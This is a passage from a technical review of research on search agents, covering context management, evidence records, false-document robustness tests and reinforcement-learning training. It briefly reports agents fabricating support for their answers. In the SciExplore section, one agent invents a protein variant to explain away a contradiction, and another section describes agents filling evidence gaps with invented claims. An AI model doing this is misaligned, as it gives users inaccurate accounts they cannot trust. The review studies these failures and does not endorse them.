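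A model's own reasoning can also make it worse at finding information. *RecaLLM* (2026) tested models on looking up a value in a long text. The prompt either named the entry to look up or gave a maths problem whose answer identified it. The models solved the maths well but were then much worse at the lookup than when the prompt named the entry, perhaps because the text they had just written interfered with it.

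*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tested agents on office tasks such as compiling a list of final exams from course pages and emails. When the material grew from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens and the instructions stayed the same, Claude Opus 4.5's score fell from 96.0% to 14.7%, and GPT-5.2's from 72.0% to 21.3%. Agents sometimes altered details that they had retrieved correctly. They also explored too little, since for most models the number of tool calls levelled off at about 96,000 tokens while the material kept growing. Some of the drop has other causes, since a larger version may contain more courses to check, and the largest exceeded Claude's context window.

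Agents may also give up early. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that 58.2% of GLM-4.7's runs on BrowseComp ended with no clear answer or with a wrong one that the model labelled as uncertain. This typically happened long before the context was full, and more often after many failed searches. Telling the model to continue, up to twice per run, reduced the share only to 57.8%.

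Shortening the context worked better. The table shows what happened on BrowseComp when Qwen3.5-397B used three of the methods that Xia and colleagues compared.

| Method | Accuracy | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 35.0% | 21.7 |
| Delete old tool results at a set length | 44.6% | 40.8 |
| Summarise the run at a set length | 46.6% | 57.7 |
| Send subtasks to helper agents that return summaries | 54.0% | 57.4 |

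Deleting old results brought most of the gain that summarising did, and both methods led to far more searching. Xia and colleagues conclude that managing the context works largely by keeping the agent searching. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026) supports this conclusion with a simpler method. When the context grew too long, its agent erased the whole history of tool calls and started again with little more than the question. This added 10.6 points on BrowseComp and 9.6 on its Chinese counterpart, and better notes can't explain the gains because the agent kept no notes.

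The last two methods in the table used almost the same number of tool calls, but helper agents scored 7 points higher than summaries, so the number of searches doesn't fully explain the scores. With GLM-4.7, summaries scored higher, so the best way to organise a run seems to depend on the model. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a later model in that family, found that restarts worked better when the agent also kept only its most recent results between them.

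### A record the agent can revise

Huang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LongHarness*, had the agent keep two explicit records. The evidence record holds short statements taken from sources. The conclusions record lists what the agent considers established, what it merely suspects, and which gaps remain. A run repeats these steps:

1. The agent chooses the gap most likely to change the answer and searches for the missing information. Search snippets only tell it where to look.
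2. It opens a passage, and the program assigns the passage a reference.
3. It adds a statement with that reference to the evidence record. If a later source corrects the statement, the agent enters a new one and the program marks the old one as superseded. The agent can also withdraw a statement altogether.
4. Once it has seen the updated evidence, it revises its conclusions and the list of gaps.
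5. When no remaining gap could change the result, it answers and cites evidence that is still active.

In the moss question, the evidence record would include Vane's death in Port Ansel, while the conclusions record would still list the burial place as unknown. That would give the agent a reason to keep looking instead of answering "Port Ansel".

The program checks that references exist, but the model has to judge whether a passage supports a statement. Superseding a piece of evidence does not automatically change the conclusions that relied on it. The full history also stays in the context, so the records add structure but don't save space in it.

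Huang and colleagues tested LongHarness on two sets of questions about Treasury documents. The first has 133 questions and 697 documents. The second has 90 questions and about twice as many documents, and its questions more often require combining figures from several sources. One question from the first set asked for the geometric mean of 80 monthly expenditures. OpenAI's Codex, a rival harness running the same model, used 4,100 for May 1942. It later identified 4,400 as the correct figure but never redid the calculation. LongHarness recorded the correct figure and noted that it still had to check whether different issues of the source agreed. It corrected two other entries during that check and got the right answer in ten actions.

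With the model GLM-5.3-Flash, LongHarness answered 60.2% of the first set and 61.1% of the second exactly. The best rivals were Claude Code on the first set, with 48.1%, and Codex on the second, with 42.2%. Huang and colleagues then removed parts of the system:

| Version | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 60.2% | 61.1% |
| Neither record | 55.6% | 53.3% |
| No conclusions record | 54.9% | 51.7% |
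| Evidence can be added but not revised | 56.4% | 51.1% |
| Both records, no instruction to search for gaps | 55.6% | 53.3% |
| Free-form notes instead of structured conclusions | 53.4% | 53.3% |

Removing both records lowered the score by 4.5 points on the first set and 7.8 on the second, or by six and seven questions. The drops are 4.3 and 6.3 points when measured against the full system's average over three runs. Even without the records, LongHarness beat the best rival by 7.5 and 11.1 points, so more than half of its lead must come from something else, such as its tools or its other instructions.

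Removing one part generally reduced performance about as much as removing both records. The parts may work only in combination, but it would be unwise to rank them based on differences of a few questions.

### A planner and a note-taker

*IterSynth* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) went further and made the notes the agent's only memory. One model alternates between two roles, planner and synthesizer. The planner sees the question and a running summary, and either writes a search query or answers. The synthesizer reads the search results and rewrites the summary, but can't search or answer. The program then discards everything except the question and the new summary.

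This keeps the context short. By contrast, when Wu and colleagues ran two larger models in the ordinary loop with a 64,000-token context, 59–65% of runs on a sample of BrowseComp questions filled the context before producing an answer.

To isolate the effect of the design, they trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model on examples from the same questions and the same teacher model. Across five benchmarks, the copy using the ordinary loop averaged 32.6% and the IterSynth copy 44.1%. In a separate comparison of run lengths, IterSynth made 8–10 searches per question and the ordinary loop more than 15. So IterSynth didn't gain by searching more, unlike the methods that Xia and colleagues tested.

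The finished IterSynth agent gets a second try when its answer doesn't address the question, which added 5 to 9 points on three benchmarks. If the ordinary loop had no second try, part of the difference in scores comes from the second try rather than the notes.

Wu and colleagues also replaced one role at a time with the untrained model. The average on three benchmarks fell from 58.9% to 41.5% with an untrained synthesizer, and to 17.8% with an untrained planner. These drops don't cleanly separate the effect of search direction from that of integration, because each role affects both. The planner also decides when to stop and writes the answer, so some of its 41-point loss may come from poor integration. The planner sees only the synthesizer's summary, so a bad summary leads to bad queries as well as bad conclusions.

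In some failed runs, the synthesizer's summary included two correct facts but left out the connection between them. For the moss question, a summary might say that Vane died in Port Ansel and that the wife's family lived in Lethbury, but omit that the family took the body to the wife's parish. The planner would then be unable to tell which town to choose.

In other runs, the search returned conflicting sources and the synthesizer accepted a wrong claim from one that looked authoritative. Once the claim was in the summary, the agent tended to look for support for it and misread evidence against it. The planner couldn't reread the original passages because they were gone. *MemReread* (2026) describes a related problem in agents that take notes while reading a long document piece by piece. When a fact is missing from the notes, such an agent can't determine whether it overwrote the fact, hasn't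 reached it yet, or the document doesn't contain it.

### Better conclusions or better searches?

Good notes could help an agent draw better conclusions and also choose better searches. To improve searches directly, *Learning Agent-Compatible Context Management for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) trains a separate model to edit an agent's context, and rewards an edit when the agent's next search finds a needed document.

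The most informative LongHarness ablation kept both records but dropped the instruction to search for gaps. It scored the same as the version with no records, which suggests that the records help mainly by directing the search. But the version that couldn't revise its evidence still had that instruction, and it lost 10 points on the second set. Correcting a statement when a better source turns up is integration, so this result suggests that the records also help with integration.

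Huang and colleagues also had a language model check whether each failed run had found the needed evidence and whether it had used that evidence in its decision. On the first set, LongHarness and Claude Code both found the evidence for 85.0% of the questions, so the whole 12-point difference came from how they used it. On the second set, LongHarness found the evidence for 87.8% of the questions and Codex for 76.7%. Measured by Shapley values, about 7 points of LongHarness's lead on that set came from finding evidence and about 12 from using it.

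This result seems to favour integration, but it comes from comparing whole systems, and LongHarness differs from its rivals in more than its records. Examining the ablated versions in the same way would show which stage gets worse when the records are removed. The stages are also hard to separate. For example, LongHarness searched other issues to check its figure for May 1942, but the benefit would count as better use of evidence it had already found.

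Supplying the documents removes much of the need to search. On AA-LCR, a set of 100 questions that each come with about 100,000 tokens of documents, LongHarness averaged 84.0% over three runs and Claude Code averaged 80.3%. The corresponding averages on the first Treasury set were 59.9% and 49.4%. LongHarness's lead in percentage points was much smaller when the documents were supplied, but it made about a fifth fewer errors on both sets. Its advantage therefore doesn't seem to depend entirely on finding the right documents, although the agents still had to locate the relevant passages within them.

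## Combining and weighing many sources

Short-answer questions like those in BrowseComp-Plus are fairly easy once a model has the right documents, as the oracle tests showed. Other research tasks stay hard even then, because the agent may have to calculate something from figures in several places, decide which of two conflicting sources to believe, or write a long report without contradicting itself.

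### Runs that visited every page

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *WebAggregator*, had an agent browse outwards from a starting page, collect related facts, and turn them into a question that takes more than copying an answer from a page. Answering it might require finding the items common to two lists or computing a standard deviation from scattered figures. Human annotators then checked and revised the test questions, leaving 159.

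GPT-5 did best, answering 28.9% of the questions correctly. To see whether agents failed because they couldn't find the right pages, Wang and colleagues picked out the runs in which an agent had visited every reference page for its question.

| Model | Accuracy on all questions | Runs that visited every reference page | Accuracy in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 25.8% | 30 | 33.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.3% | 38 | 42.1% |
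| Qwen3-32B | 14.5% | 22 | 9.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on similar questions | 26.4% | 28 | 35.7% |

(The 9.7% can't be exact, since two correct answers out of 22 would be 9.1% and three would be 13.6%.)

Wang and colleagues describe these as results with perfect retrieval, and conclude that reasoning is what limits research agents. But the agents found the pages themselves, whereas an oracle test would have supplied them. They probably found them more often on the easier questions, and may not have seen the relevant part of each page.

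Agents didn't always need the reference pages either. Claude's 28.3% accuracy amounts to 45 correct answers, 16 of them from runs that visited every reference page. If both figures describe the same runs, the other 29 came from the 121 runs that missed at least one page, an accuracy of 24%. The same calculation gives 24% for GPT-4.1. The agents must often have found the same facts elsewhere or managed without some of them. On BrowseComp-Plus, however, agents that missed the documents containing the answer were almost never right.

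Still, Claude failed in 22 of the 38 runs where it had visited every reference page. Wang and colleagues read through failed runs and found agents that misinterpreted evidence, rounded a number too early, or continued from a mistake without correcting it. They also list agents that settled for incomplete secondary sources, which is hard to reconcile with having visited every reference page.

The last two rows of the table suggest that an agent can learn to use its evidence better. With training, the number of runs that visited every page rose only from 22 to 28, but accuracy in those runs rose from about 10% to 36%. The gain is seven or eight correct answers, so it is only a rough estimate of the effect.

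### One agent's evidence, another agent's answer

Shao and colleagues isolated the final step differently, in the exchange described earlier for a single pair of agents. They had each of four trained agents answer from the finished runs of the other three, of the untrained model Base, and of Base with worked examples in its prompt. The table shows the change in F1 (on a scale of 0 to 100) relative to the answers of the agent that did the searching.

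| Agent that answers | From other trained agents | From Base | From Base with examples | Average over all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | +0.59 | +3.50 | +1.10 | +1.27 |
| ReSearch | +0.02 | +2.99 | +1.89 | +0.99 |
| DeepResearcher | −0.14 | +2.24 | +1.45 | +0.65 |
| ASearcher | −0.25 | +0.93 | +1.46 | +0.33 |

Search-R1 gained the most, but its average gain was still small. Nearly all the improvement came from answering in place of an untrained model. When the trained agents answered from each other's evidence, the average change was only 0.06 points. No agent answered a second time from its own run, so some of the gains may come from a second look at the evidence.

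These 2025 agents were trained from models much smaller than today's best, and the questions have short answers that require little synthesis. We therefore can't infer from the results how much a current agent would gain from better synthesis on a harder task.

### One false document among true ones

Combining sources is harder when one of them is wrong. *DRNoise* (2026) tests this with 100 invented tasks, each with two chains of records that lead to the same answer. One task asks which supplier held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. In the first chain, a directory matches suppliers to codes, and other records give certificate dates, delivery schedules and arrival times. The second chain reaches the same answer through payment accounts and gate records. The agent has to combine several records to identify the supplier, Brindle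 Components, because no single record is enough.

Each agent attempts every task in two versions. In the clean version, it searches the true records mixed in with the BrowseComp-Plus collection. The noisy version adds one plausible document that states a wrong answer. For the supplier task, this is a trade publication's review saying that Orison Fabrication met both conditions. The question, the true records and the search tool stay the same, but the extra document can affect the run indirectly by changing which results rank highest and what the agent searches for next.

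The table gives averages over three runs. The last column shows how often an agent gave the planted answer on tasks it had solved in the clean version.

| Model | Clean | With the false document | Switched to the planted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
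| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

One document lowered the four stronger models' scores by 66 to 88 percentage points. Qwen3-32B's score fell by only 7 points, but it had solved few tasks to begin with.

All five models ran in the same simple loop, where GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 66 points. GPT-5.4 also ran in MiroFlow, a harness with a main agent and a helper, where its accuracy fell by 48 points, from 70% to 22%. Because MiroFlow ran only once and had different limits, the comparison mainly shows that the problem occurs in both harnesses.

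The main experiment is harsh in that the only document stating an answer directly is always false. A plain statement in a real trade publication is probably right more often than not, so trusting one may be a reasonable habit, even though it always fails here. The source made some difference to GPT-5.4, which switched to the planted answer on 84% of the tasks it had solved when the claim came from a trade review and 54% when it came from an anonymous forum post. But it gave the trade review about as much weight as an official audit report.

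### Poor judgement or too little checking?

An agent could accept the false answer because it never looked for records that contradict it, or because it found them and drew the wrong conclusion. The *DRNoise* team separates the two possibilities with a formula much like the one for accuracy:

chance of the false answer = (1 − r)·d₀ + r·d₁

Here r is the chance that the agent finds records ruling out the false answer before it stops searching, d₀ is the chance that it gives the false answer if it hasn't found those records, and d₁ is the chance that it gives the false answer if it has.

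The formula shows how an agent with perfect judgement could still do badly. Suppose it takes five more searches to rule out the false answer, and the agent has a 20% chance of stopping before each one. Then r is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. If the agent accepts the false answer whenever it stops early, and only then, it will be wrong about 67% of the time. A larger search budget wouldn't help, because the agent stops by choice.

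The team did not measure r across the benchmark, but its follow-up tests on GPT-5.4 mostly suggest that the model checked too little. They start from a single pair of runs in which GPT-5.4 solved 81 clean tasks and 12 noisy ones. Adding the false document cut the average number of searches from 7.1 to 4.5, and the number of tasks with a complete chain of records from 45 to 16. But these figures don't prove that the evidence was insufficient, because GPT-5.4 solved many clean tasks without retrieving a complete chain.

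The team then gave GPT-5.4 all the records for each task, with no searching. It answered all 100 correctly without the false document and 91 with it. Those 91 include at least 59 of the 68 tasks on which it had switched to the planted answer, so it could reconcile the sources when it had them all.

The agent's instructions also made a large difference. A general request to verify the answer raised the noisy score from 12 to 28. Warning the agent that some documents might be summaries that state an answer, and telling it to check them against individual records, raised the score to 67. This second prompt nearly reveals the trap, so the 67 isn't a fair estimate of what a better agent would do without the warning. But it shows that GPT-5.4 could find and use the true records with the same search tool.

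Some failures look like poor integration. In a variant of the supplier task, GPT-5.4 retrieved a record showing that a shipment from Rook Machining, due at 11:30, arrived at 12:06. It had also retrieved enough to identify the right supplier. Two searches later it retrieved evidence of the late arrival again, but it still answered Rook Machining. In another run, it stopped after two searches without finding anything that could settle the question. The team chose three such runs as illustrations, so they don't show how common each kind of failure is.

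Most of the damage seems to come from how the agent directed its search. Its reasoning led it to stop before it had gathered enough evidence. The test that supplied all the records may overstate this, because it gave the model roughly 16 true records against one false document, with no unrelated pages. A more precise test would give the model only the documents from one of its failed runs, after checking that they rule out the false answer. If the model then answered correctly, the problem would be keeping track of evidence during a search.

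### Telling an agent what its research missed

Search direction also matters for long reports. In *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*, Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three models write reports with citations on 50 research tasks. A separate model graded each report against a rubric that experts had written for that task.

The agents then revised their reports under two conditions. In the self-reflection condition, an agent received its report and a request to improve it, but no information about what was wrong. In the guidance condition, another model used the criteria the report had met or missed to identify where the research had fallen short. It then gave advice on two or three themes, such as consulting the text of a law instead of relying on policy summaries, but the agent had to find the material itself.

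| Score out of 100 | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report | 37.8 | 44.8 | 57.2 |
| Change after self-reflection | +2.4 | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| Change after guidance | +15.4 | +11.4 | +8.2 |
| Further change after a second round of guidance | +1.3 | −5.0 | +4.0 |

Self-reflection made all three agents do more research, but it hardly changed their scores. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's revised reports met 199 criteria that the originals had missed, but no longer met 198 others.

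The model and search service were the same in both conditions, so the larger gain came from the advice. The agents could evidently find and use much of the missing material once they knew what kind to look for. In a report on detecting deepfakes, for example, GPT-4.1 had summarised regulation only in general terms. After the advice, it found the relevant article of the EU's AI Act and the compliance date, and its score rose from 50 to 79.

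This suggests that poorly directed searches limited the reports more than too little searching did. But the size of the gain is a poor estimate of what an agent could achieve by planning better on its own. The advice came from the same rubric that determined the score, so it partly revealed what the grader would reward. It also covered which points of analysis to strengthen, so some of the improvement may have come from better integration.

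The agents rewrote their reports from scratch after each round of guidance. In the second round, GPT-4.1 kept only 27% of its earlier sources and lost 24% of the criteria it had previously met, which more than cancelled its gains. DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept 54% of its sources, lost only 9% of the criteria and continued to improve. The agents had their previous reports in front of them, so dropping a correct fact was a failure of integration. Better notes might help, but the experiment didn't test them.

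### Correct entries in incomplete tables

A table makes it easier to check whether an agent can combine individual facts into a consistent whole. *SciExplore* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) includes 18 tasks in which an agent must compile a comparison table from scientific papers. OpenAI Deep Research did best, getting 30.1% of cells right but only 18.6% of rows entirely right. Tang and colleagues conclude that agents often find isolated facts but fail to assemble them.

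Much of the shortfall comes simply from missing rows. OpenAI's agent identified only 30.0% of the items that should have had a row. Errors and gaps in the rows it did start account for only about 11 points. Tang and colleagues also recognise missing items as a main constraint, and attribute them to searches that were too narrow.

The gap between cell and row scores is also partly arithmetic. OpenAI's agent fully completed about 62% of the rows it had started. If a row has five entries and each is right 91% of the time, independently of the others, about 62% of rows will be completely right. A low row score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the agent has particular trouble assembling facts.

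Comparing two agents gives better evidence about what happens after they find the items. Google's Gemini Deep Research identified 29.8% of the items, almost the same share as OpenAI's agent, but got only 7.4% of the rows right, about a quarter of those it had started. Formatting may explain some of the difference between the agents, since Gemini's followed the required table layout in 10 of the 18 tasks and OpenAI's in 16. The agents may also have identified different items, and filling in a row can require further searching.

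Some individual cases are more clearly failures in weighing evidence. An agent compiling a table of brain-stimulation studies took a sample size of 20 from a paper's abstract, although the text it had opened also showed that only 18 people finished the experiment.

In another task, the agent had to name a drug's target protein, given that the protein was 604 amino acids long. A model without search answered correctly. A model with search guessed a different protein and found through search that it was about 1,956 amino acids long. It then explained away the mismatch by inventing a 604-amino-acid version of that protein.

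### What report grades can and can't separate

Reports are harder to grade than tables, and researchers usually have a language model grade them. Suppose the moss question called for a report, and the rubric required it to say that Vane is buried in Lethbury. A report that omits this would fail the criterion whether the agent never found the parish record, found it and forgot it, or wrongly preferred another source. A grader that sees only the report can't tell which of these happened.

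Scoring facts and analysis separately doesn't solve the problem. In one task, Sabharwal and colleagues asked an agent to analyze how efficiently CME Group, a financial exchange operator, generates cash. In its revised report, the agent said that a quarterly cash-flow figure was unavailable, and every calculation that depended on it failed. The score for breadth and depth of analysis fell from 28.6 to zero. The main cause was the missing figure, although the score alone would suggest poor reasoning.

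Rubrics may also favour gathering information over weighing it. Of the 1,998 criteria for the 50 tasks, 1,052 concerned factual accuracy and 418 concerned breadth and depth of analysis. A report can therefore score much higher by including more of the expected facts, even if the agent is no better at weighing them.

Yu and colleagues examined the process as well as the report by having GPT-5 label the errors in 100 runs from each of two report-writing agents. GPT-5 found no errors in 44 of one agent's runs and 13 of the other's, but their average report scores were fairly close, at 0.536 and 0.480. The agents may have worked very differently despite their similar scores. The labels may also be unreliable, especially since the agent with more error-free runs was itself running on GPT-5.

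The labels don't cleanly separate the two sources of error either. In 80 of the weaker agent's runs, GPT-5 found "synthesis hallucination", meaning claims the evidence didn't support. Yu and colleagues define this as the agent filling gaps in incomplete evidence from memory or invention. Better searching might therefore have prevented many of these errors, even though the name sounds like a failure of integration. An agent with good judgement would still have admitted the gap.

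Changing one part of an agent avoids some of these problems. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Evidence*, started with a GPT-5 agent that kept a record of how it reached each page. They then added tools for checking claims across sources and combining only the supported ones. The agent's score rose from 45.7% to 47.5% on DeepResearchBench, a set of report-writing tasks, and from 10.5% to 13.3% on 296 difficult questions of their own. The gains are small and may not come entirely from better integration, because an agent that finds an unsupported claim may search again.

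For criteria about specific facts, graders could tell retrieval gaps from utilization gaps by checking whether a missing fact appears in the text the agent retrieved. This check would work less well for criteria such as a balanced conclusion, which no single passage can satisfy. For those, researchers could compare reports that several models write from the same fixed set of documents. However, the models would then no longer choose what to look for, which is where the guided agents seem to have had the most to gain.

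## What reinforcement learning improves in a search agent

Developers often train search agents with reinforcement learning, using a reward based only on the final answer. When accuracy rises, the reward doesn't show whether the agent learned to search better, to draw better conclusions, or to phrase its answers the way the grader expects.

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version of this training that later studies often build on. A model works through a question in the usual loop, and after each query a program inserts the top three Wikipedia passages. The run receives a reward of 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then makes the text of successful runs more likely and the text of failed runs less likely, skipping the retrieved passages because the model didn't write them. The training questions come from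 HotpotQA and Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 43.1% on seven question sets when trained this way, compared with 27.6% after similar training without a search tool.

The reward applies to the whole run, so training makes a good query less likely if the run ends in a wrong answer, and a poor query more likely if the model answers correctly from what it already knows.

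### Sixteen ways to share a run

Chandradevan and colleagues used CO-GRAFT, described earlier, to find out what this training changes. In this method, a trained agent and the model it started from split four roles within one run: the reasoning before each action (R), the decision to search or answer (D), the query text (Q), and the final answer text (A).

A model normally writes its reasoning and the marker for its next action in a single output. The program therefore deletes the marker and has whichever model controls decisions write it again from the same text.

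Chandradevan and colleagues scored all 16 assignments of roles to models on the same 1,000 questions. Let v(S) be the exact-match score when the trained model controls the roles in the set S and the untrained model controls the rest. The Shapley value of role i is:

φᵢ = sum of w(S) × [v(S with i added) − v(S)], over every set S of the other three roles

w(S) = |S|! × (3 − |S|)! ÷ 4!

Here |S| is the number of roles in S. The weight is 1/4 when the trained model controls none or all of the other roles, and 1/12 when it controls one or two of them.

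The interaction among a set of roles T is:

m(T) = sum of (−1)^(|T| − |S|) × v(S), over every set S contained in T

For reasoning and decision, this works out as v(R, D) − v(R) − v(D) + v(none), the same quantity as the 0.06 in the earlier two-part example. A positive interaction means that part of the gain requires both roles. A negative one means that the roles overlap, for instance because either one alone would correct some of the same errors. Dividing each interaction equally among its roles gives the Shapley value again:

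φᵢ = sum of m(T) ÷ |T|, over every set T that includes i

Training raised the score of Qwen2.5-3B base on Natural Questions from 15.8% to 45.2%, a gain of 29.4 points. The table shows how the four Shapley values are calculated, in points.

| Role | Alone | Half of pairs | Third of triples | Quarter of four-way term | Shapley value | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 18.8 | −0.7 | 2.9 | −0.4 | 20.6 | 70% |
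| Decision | 0.6 | −1.3 | 3.0 | −0.4 | 1.9 | 7% |
| Query | 2.5 | −2.1 | 1.8 | −0.4 | 1.8 | 6% |
| Answer | 5.7 | −3.3 | 3.0 | −0.4 | 5.0 | 17% |

If the trained model writes only the reasoning, the score rises by 18.8 points. The interactions add little, so for this agent the 70% share mostly reflects the effect of trained reasoning alone.

However, the reasoning role also includes keeping to the required format, as Chandradevan and colleagues acknowledge. The model gave a well-formed answer to only 53% of the questions before training and 98% afterwards. If the untrained model had given well-formed answers as often as the trained one, and its accuracy on those answers had stayed the same, it would have scored about 29%, which closes nearly half the gap. Some of the 70% therefore probably comes from the model learning to finish a run properly.

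### How the shares vary

The shares differ a great deal between models. These are the results on Natural Questions for agents trained with GRPO, one of the two training algorithms in the study:

| Starting model | Gain in points | Well-formed answers | Reasoning | Decision | Query | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B base | 29.4 | 53% → 98% | 70% | 7% | 6% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 22.7 | 79% → 100% | 40% | 9% | 13% | 38% |
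| Qwen2.5-3B instruct | 19.5 | 97% → 100% | 36% | 21% | 4% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5-7B instruct | 11.0 | 97% → 99% | 34% | 6% | 14% | 46% |
| Llama-3.2-3B base | 31.6 | 66% → 100% | 33% | 18% | 15% | 34% |
| Llama-3.2-1B base | 15.1 | 40% → 100% | 27% | 26% | 0% | 47% |
| Llama-3.2-1B instruct | 16.1 | 68% → 98% | −23% | 41% | 16% | 66% |

("Instruct" models have already had training in following instructions, and "base" models have not.)

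The query's share never exceeded 16%, here or on HotpotQA. On HotpotQA, where questions usually need two facts, the reasoning share was larger for six of the seven models.

Llama-3.2-1B base gained 15 points even though it rarely searched before training and never did afterwards. Llama-3.2-3B instruct went from 1.4 searches per question to none, though it gained too little for its shares to be reliable. A reward for correct answers can evidently teach a model to stop searching.

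The shares also don't show how much the roles depend on each other. For Llama-3.2-3B base, trained reasoning alone added only 0.1 points and trained decisions alone lowered the score by 2.5, but their interaction added 8.8. A developer therefore couldn't expect to get a third of the gain by putting only the trained reasoning into the old agent, even though reasoning's share is 33%. In Qwen2.5-3B instruct, the roles overlapped, so their separate effects add up to 34.6 points, more than the total gain of 19.5.

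### Better passages, better answers or better formatting?

A further test separated the effect of finding documents from the effect of using them, in two Qwen2.5 agents with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Giving the untrained model the passages that the trained agent had found raised its score by at most 3 points. Having the trained model write the reasoning raised the score by 11–22 points, both with live search and with the trained agent's passages held fixed. Reasoning can't bring in new documents when the passages are fixed, so most of its benefit came after retrieval.

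The 3 points may understate the value of better passages, because they were measured on a model that often fails to give a usable answer. In the product formula, this means counting the gain from gathering first, while u is still low. The same passages could be worth more to a model that already uses them well.

Much of the answer role's share came from formatting. Exact-match scoring would reject "Vane is buried in Lethbury" if the reference answer were "Lethbury". When Chandradevan and colleagues scored Qwen2.5-7B base more leniently on Natural Questions, the answer share fell from 38% to −5%. For Llama-3.2-1B instruct, the answer role kept much of its credit under lenient scoring, so the content of that model's answers apparently improved too.

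In *s3*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) provide independent evidence of the formatting effect. They had an untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer questions from the documents that a 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent had retrieved. The untrained model's exact-match score was 17.3%, compared with 43.6% for the agent's own answers. But when they also accepted answers that contained the right name or that a language model judged correct, the untrained model scored 54.0% and the agent 52.7%, so by that measure training had not improved how well the agent answered from its documents.

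The decision role has a similarly simple explanation. An agent might learn to judge when it has enough evidence, or just learn how many searches a type of question usually needs. Chandradevan and colleagues replaced the trained decisions with a fixed number of searches, and the best fixed number scored within one point of the full agent. For Qwen2.5-3B, the best number was one search on Natural Questions and two on HotpotQA. They chose it using the test questions, which slightly favours the fixed rule. Still, there is little sign that these agents learned to stop based on what they had found.

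### A negative share for reasoning

Chandradevan and colleagues also compared two training algorithms, GRPO and PPO. GRPO evaluates a run by comparing its reward with those of other runs on the same question, while PPO uses a second model to predict how well a run should do. For three of the four starting models, the same roles mattered most with both algorithms.

The exception was Qwen2.5-7B base, which learned to use all four permitted searches on nearly every Natural Questions item with PPO but averaged 1.1 searches with GRPO. The total gains were similar, at 20.8 and 22.7 points, but decision accounted for 77% of the PPO gain, answer for 39%, query for 11% and reasoning for −27%.

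A negative share means that using the trained model for reasoning lowered the score on a weighted average over the possible combinations. This doesn't necessarily mean that training damaged the agent's reasoning. The passage test apparently included this agent, and in that test trained reasoning added at least 11 points when the untrained model did everything else. If so, the trained reasoning must have lowered the score in combinations where the trained model also controlled other roles. Chandradevan and colleagues warn that in cases like this the shares need to be read alongside the interactions.

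### Training only the search

If better queries account for only a small share of an agent's improvement, it could be because better queries don't help much, or because rewarding the final answer is a poor way to teach them. Experiments that reward searching directly can help distinguish these explanations.

In s3, a 7-billion-parameter model learns only to search and to select useful documents, and a separate model that never changes writes the answer. The reward is the improvement over a single search:

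reward = accuracy with the searcher's documents − accuracy with the top three results for the original question

Jiang and colleagues trained on 2,400 questions that the single search had failed to answer, while Search-R1 used about 170,000. In the table, the same Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model, without further training, writes every answer, so the differences in lenient scores come from the retrieved documents.

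| Source of the documents | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | Average of six sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search with the original question | 62.1% | 46.6% | 13.0% | 48.5% |
| Untrained model, searching repeatedly | 63.2% | 50.9% | 16.4% | 51.6% |
| Search-R1 | 61.3% | 58.6% | 27.6% | 54.0% |
| s3 | 66.1% | 59.0% | 23.9% | 56.1% |

Search-R1 learned to gather better evidence, but only where it was hard to find. On Natural Questions, the documents it retrieved were no more useful than those found by searching for the question itself. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the three question sets, its documents more than doubled the score. s3 did slightly better on average with far fewer training questions, though part of its advantage may come from choosing which documents to pass on, which partly depends on judgement.

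In *Beyond Outcome Reward*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained one model in two stages. In the first stage, a run earned a reward if the correct answer appeared anywhere in the retrieved text, whatever the model finally answered. In the second, the reward depended only on the final answer. They call this method DeSA, for decoupling search and answering.

In 23.4% of runs, a 3-billion-parameter agent trained on final answers alone skipped searching, repeated a query, or wrote one that the program couldn't use. The retrieved text contained the answer in 43% of these runs and 64% of the others, although harder questions may account for some of the difference.

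| | Final-answer reward only | After DeSA's first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with faulty searching | 23.4% | 14.6% | 7.0% |
| Answer present in retrieved text | 59.5% | 62.6% | 64.5% |
| Exact match | 36.0% | 29.2% | 40.3% |

By a rough estimate from the product formula, gathering accounts for about 3.1 points of the 4.3-point advantage in exact match and integration for 1.2, assuming neither agent was ever right without retrieving the answer. DeSA's lead over the published Search-R1 scores is smaller, averaging 2.7 points across the seven question sets. More than half of that lead comes from Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions.

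After about 50 steps of training on search alone, the share of runs that retrieved the answer kept rising, but exact match fell sharply as the model lost its ability to answer from the documents it collected. Wang and colleagues recommend switching to the second stage just before that drop.

DeSA's first stage still gives every search in a run the same credit, so a more precise reward should help further. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (Huang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) built 14,000 training questions with known supporting passages for each step. Training still rewarded the agent, Qwen3-4B, for its final answer, but also credited each query according to how much new evidence it found compared with other runs at the same step.

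Average F1 on seven question sets rose from 51.3 with the final-answer reward alone to 54.3 with the added credit. When Huang and colleagues shuffled the credit among runs, so that it no longer went to the query that had earned it, F1 was 52.2. About two thirds of the gain therefore depended on rewarding the right query.

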